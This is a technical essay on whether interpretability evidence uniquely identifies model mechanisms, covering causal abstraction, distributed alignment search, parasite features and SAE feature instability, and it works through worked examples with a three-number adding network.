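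The conclusion is that the model uses this feature to compute its answer. Most controls test whether the edit was clean, and the output is easy to check. Researchers much less often test the last premise, uniqueness, which is that no other hypothesis predicts the same output. The argument fails without this premise, because if two hypotheses both predict Sacramento, observing Sacramento is not evidence for one over the other.

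### A network that adds three numbers

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. The algorithm describes a network if each of its variables matches some part of the network, and changing the variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory as a common language for activation patching, SAEs, steering and many other methods.

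*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesized algorithm stores x + y at some location in the network and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but copies in the activation at that location from a run on (4, 5, 6). This is an interchange intervention, an activation patch whose result the researcher compares with the algorithm's prediction. The stored sum changes from 3 to 9, so the answer should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the algorithm's predictions hold for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for z at another location, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

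This pair of inputs is a poor test of uniqueness because each number in the second input is 3 larger than in the first, so replacing any two of them raises the answer by 6. The input (4, 6, 9) is a better test.

| What the location stores | Answer after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after copying from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
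| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

Some rival explanations can't be ruled out by any choice of inputs. Suppose the location holds x and y separately, as h = (x, y), and the last layer adds them to z. Copying all of h then gives the same answers as copying a stored sum. A perfect result therefore shows that x and y affect the answer through this location, but not that the network has added them by that point.

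Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested such hypotheses on a GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned to add three numbers, x, y and z. They could locate the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, x + y fitted better than the other two pairwise sums but was still only partly accurate.

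The hypothesis that the network stores the total fitted perfectly at every layer, even where the three numbers were still separate. This hypothesis is easy to satisfy because a patch that replaces everything affecting the answer will make the network give the second input's answer, whatever it has computed so far. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report how many inputs a more detailed hypothesis can explain at each level of accuracy, and they allow different algorithms for different inputs.

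### How distributed alignment search works

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so there may be no separate set of neurons to copy. DAS, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a subspace instead. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it as a gradient-based search over linear subspaces. If h_b is the activation on the original input and h_s the activation on the second input, the patched activation is

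h_b + QᵀQ(h_s − h_b),

where the rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the part of h_b that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone.

In the adding network with h = (x, y), let Q be the single direction (1, 1)/√2. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 6, 9) give h_b = (1, 2) and h_s = (4, 6). Their difference is (3, 4), and its component along Q is (3.5, 3.5). Adding this component to h_b gives the patched activation (4.5, 5.5), and the network outputs 4.5 + 5.5 + 3 = 13, as the hypothesis about x + y predicts.

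Training adjusts Q, but not the network, to make the patched outputs match the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test input pairs on which they match. This score should be compared with a baseline, since guessing between two equally common answers would score about 50%. A high score can also come from a pathway that the network doesn't ordinarily use, as happened with the pathways Liu and Chen planted.

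The rotation in DAS is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that describes the activation in new coordinates. A researcher converts the activation, replaces some of the new coordinates and converts it back. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that more than one map can connect a given network to a given algorithm. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the rule for carrying out an intervention as part of the abstraction under test, so a high score is evidence for the algorithm and the map together.

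The adding network shows how much the map matters. One algorithm computes x − y, then adds 2y and z, which always gives the right total. Swapping x − y between the same two inputs changes it from −1 to −2 and lowers the algorithm's answer from 6 to 5.

No single direction Q can reproduce this for every pair of inputs. The obvious candidate, (1, −1)/√2, leaves the sum of the two coordinates unchanged, so the network still answers 6. But the map from (x, y) to (x − y, y) is also linear and reversible. Setting its first coordinate to −2 and keeping y = 2 gives x = 0, so the network answers 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. The same procedure gives a perfect match for every pair of inputs. Whether the network passes the test for x − y therefore depends on which maps the researcher allows.

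### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
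- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct activation, so the map can use that activation to look up the value of any variable and store it in one coordinate. If a swap creates a combination of coordinate values that no input produces, the map can convert it into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

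The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, if we ignore rounding. The condition on outputs can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice.

In their experiments, flexible maps reached high accuracy even when the network couldn't solve the task. The task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm being tested first determines the order in which the names appear. The flexible maps, which were small reversible neural networks, reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model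 was fully trained.

Finding such a map isn't always easy. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the hypothesis that the network copies its first input scored about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this score to their flexible map being too small.

### Limiting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This has some justification, because a network's layers read activations through matrix multiplication, so linear directions are easy for them to use. Scores from linear maps also followed the model's ability much more closely than scores from flexible maps did. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map would make almost any proposed variable appear to fit.

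Linear maps can also make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one extra neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into one variable, which the paper calls a parasite feature. Swapping the subject's gender then appears to change the verb.

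For example, suppose the gender neuron g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", the verb coordinate n is −3 for both, and the verb becomes plural when n is positive. A linear map can read g and add 4 to n for each unit increase in g. Copying the variable from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence then raises g by 2 and n by 8. This makes n equal to 5, so the model outputs "are".

A rotation is safer because it must read and write along the same direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with the gender axis, a difference of G in gender moves n by G·cos θ·sin θ, which is at most G/2. Here G is 2, so n rises to at most −2 and the verb stays singular. With a larger gender signal, even a rotation could produce a parasite feature.

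An SAE feature is less constrained than a rotation because its encoder and decoder needn't match. *Parasite Features* suggests that an SAE might merge two unrelated directions into one feature, though its experiments use DAS.

The experiments found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the subject's gender could control whether the verb was singular or plural. That hypothesis is implausible, since the model doesn't ordinarily write "the woman are". The other case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do this by storing whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone didn't locate such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

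Deleting the two-dimensional subspace that the map used lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The subspace could control the tens digit, but ordinary addition apparently didn't depend on it. The deletion test isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Edits could also make the same carry signal shift the answer by amounts other than 10. This is direct evidence that a successful edit doesn't identify a unique variable, since the method would also have confirmed variables that ordinary addition doesn't need.

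One way to look for a parasite feature is to move activations around the two-dimensional space and plot how the output changes. For the carry variable, the direction that separated the two kinds of sum was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions were aligned.

### Requiring success on new inputs

A map that acts as a lookup table should fail on inputs outside the table, so researchers can also require the map to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names.

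Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and give generalisation a central role. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm even if the map is bizarre, but deny that every such statement is a good explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the network does in untested cases. For example, if a network really compares two numbers, the same variables should work whether a price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They cite research in which variables located with linear maps did help predict behaviour on variants of a task.

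The new inputs have to differ enough from the original ones. Parasite features worked on held-out sentences, and flexible maps generalised to new sentences when the names were familiar. For the carry variable, three-digit sums or sums written out in words would be a harder test, but even these sums might not expose a parasite feature if both of its directions keep their roles.

### Features that change with the random seed

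Different sets of SAE features can reconstruct activations about equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't identify a unique set. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared only a minority of their features across random seeds, but the share depends on the set-up. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

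Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features often responded to spelling or punctuation rather than to broader concepts.

Although individual unstable features rarely recurred, together they covered similar subspaces in different SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often learn different directions within a shared region. However, that region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59% to 65%), and any two subspaces of that size overlap a lot.

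As an example of unstable features, suppose two SAEs cover the same plane with different features, and the output equals h₁. The first SAE has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has features along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Turning each feature up by 10 changes the output by 10 and 0 in the first SAE, and by 8 and −6 in the second. All four results are correct as claims about the edited network. But a researcher using the first SAE would say that one feature matters, while a researcher using the second would say that two features have opposite effects.

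Both researchers would get the same result if they swapped the whole plane between two runs, so a claim about the plane doesn't depend on the seed. In this example the edits can also resolve the disagreement, because weighting the second SAE's directions by their effects gives 8(0.8, 0.6) − 6(−0.6, 0.8) = (10, 0), which points along the only direction that affects the output. In a real network the effects may be nonlinear, so this direction could vary from prompt to prompt.

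Even a feature that appears with every seed may reflect a bias that all the SAEs share, not something the network uses.

### Stating what the evidence leaves open

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should state three things explicitly in every claim. The estimand is the exact quantity they want to know, such as the average change in the probability of "Sacramento" over a set of prompts. The intervention class is the set of edits they consider, such as error-preserving edits to certain features within a given range of strengths. The equivalence class is the set of all explanations that the evidence can't distinguish.

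A quantity is identifiable if the evidence fixes its value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that without identifiability, data can't distinguish between hypotheses. In the example with two SAEs, reconstruction quality can identify the plane but not the directions within it. For some purposes, that may be enough. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) similarly proposes that researchers could ask whether all of a method's best solutions share the properties they care about, rather than whether the method recovers the "true" variables.

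In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The result depends on how strictly one reads such words, so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

A researcher can usually test a claim about what a model would have done on a particular prompt under a different intervention by rerunning the prompt with that intervention, so it is too pessimistic to regard such claims as largely unverifiable. Deciding which intervention counts as "removing Texas" remains difficult.

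Choosing which variables to test is partly subjective. Causal inference starts from a list of variables, so it can't by itself determine what belongs on the list. Suppose a feature is active on "Dallas", "the Alamo" and "cowboy hat". One researcher might call it a Texas feature, and another might call it a feature for things people associate with Texas. The two labels lead to different hypotheses and different tests, and neither researcher will learn about a variable that nobody defined. Researchers therefore have good reason to have people check labelled examples, and to publish the labelling procedure along with the code.

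### Whether prediction is all a variable needs

There is a strong case that none of this matters much as long as the predictions come true. On an interventionist view like Woodward's, a causal explanation describes what would happen if something were different. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a successful alignment does this. It also lets a researcher change one variable while leaving the others alone. If the aim is to explain one fixed behaviour of one network, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand. The subjectivity of labels is no objection either, because people who disagree about whether to call a feature "Texas" can still agree on whether the model answered "Sacramento".

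This is mostly right, but it depends on which interventions the variable predicts. In the adding network, x + y and x − y each predict the result of every swap under their own maps. Setting the variables in other ways distinguishes them, because only changing x + y has a well-defined effect on the answer. Similarly, the parasitic carry variable predicted the results of swaps but not what happened when the researchers deleted it. A new kind of intervention can therefore distinguish between candidate variables when thousands more swaps would not.

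Testing the rival explanations directly also helps. If a location in the adding network holds x and y separately, swapping x alone can change the answer from 6 to 9. If it holds only their sum, no swap there will have the effect of changing x alone for every pair of inputs.

In the Dallas experiment, one rival hypothesis is that the California feature represents the answer "Sacramento" rather than the state. Both hypotheses predict the result of the original swap, but their predictions differ if the prompt asks for the state's largest city. Swapping in the feature should then produce "Los Angeles" if it represents the state, but still "Sacramento" if it represents the answer.
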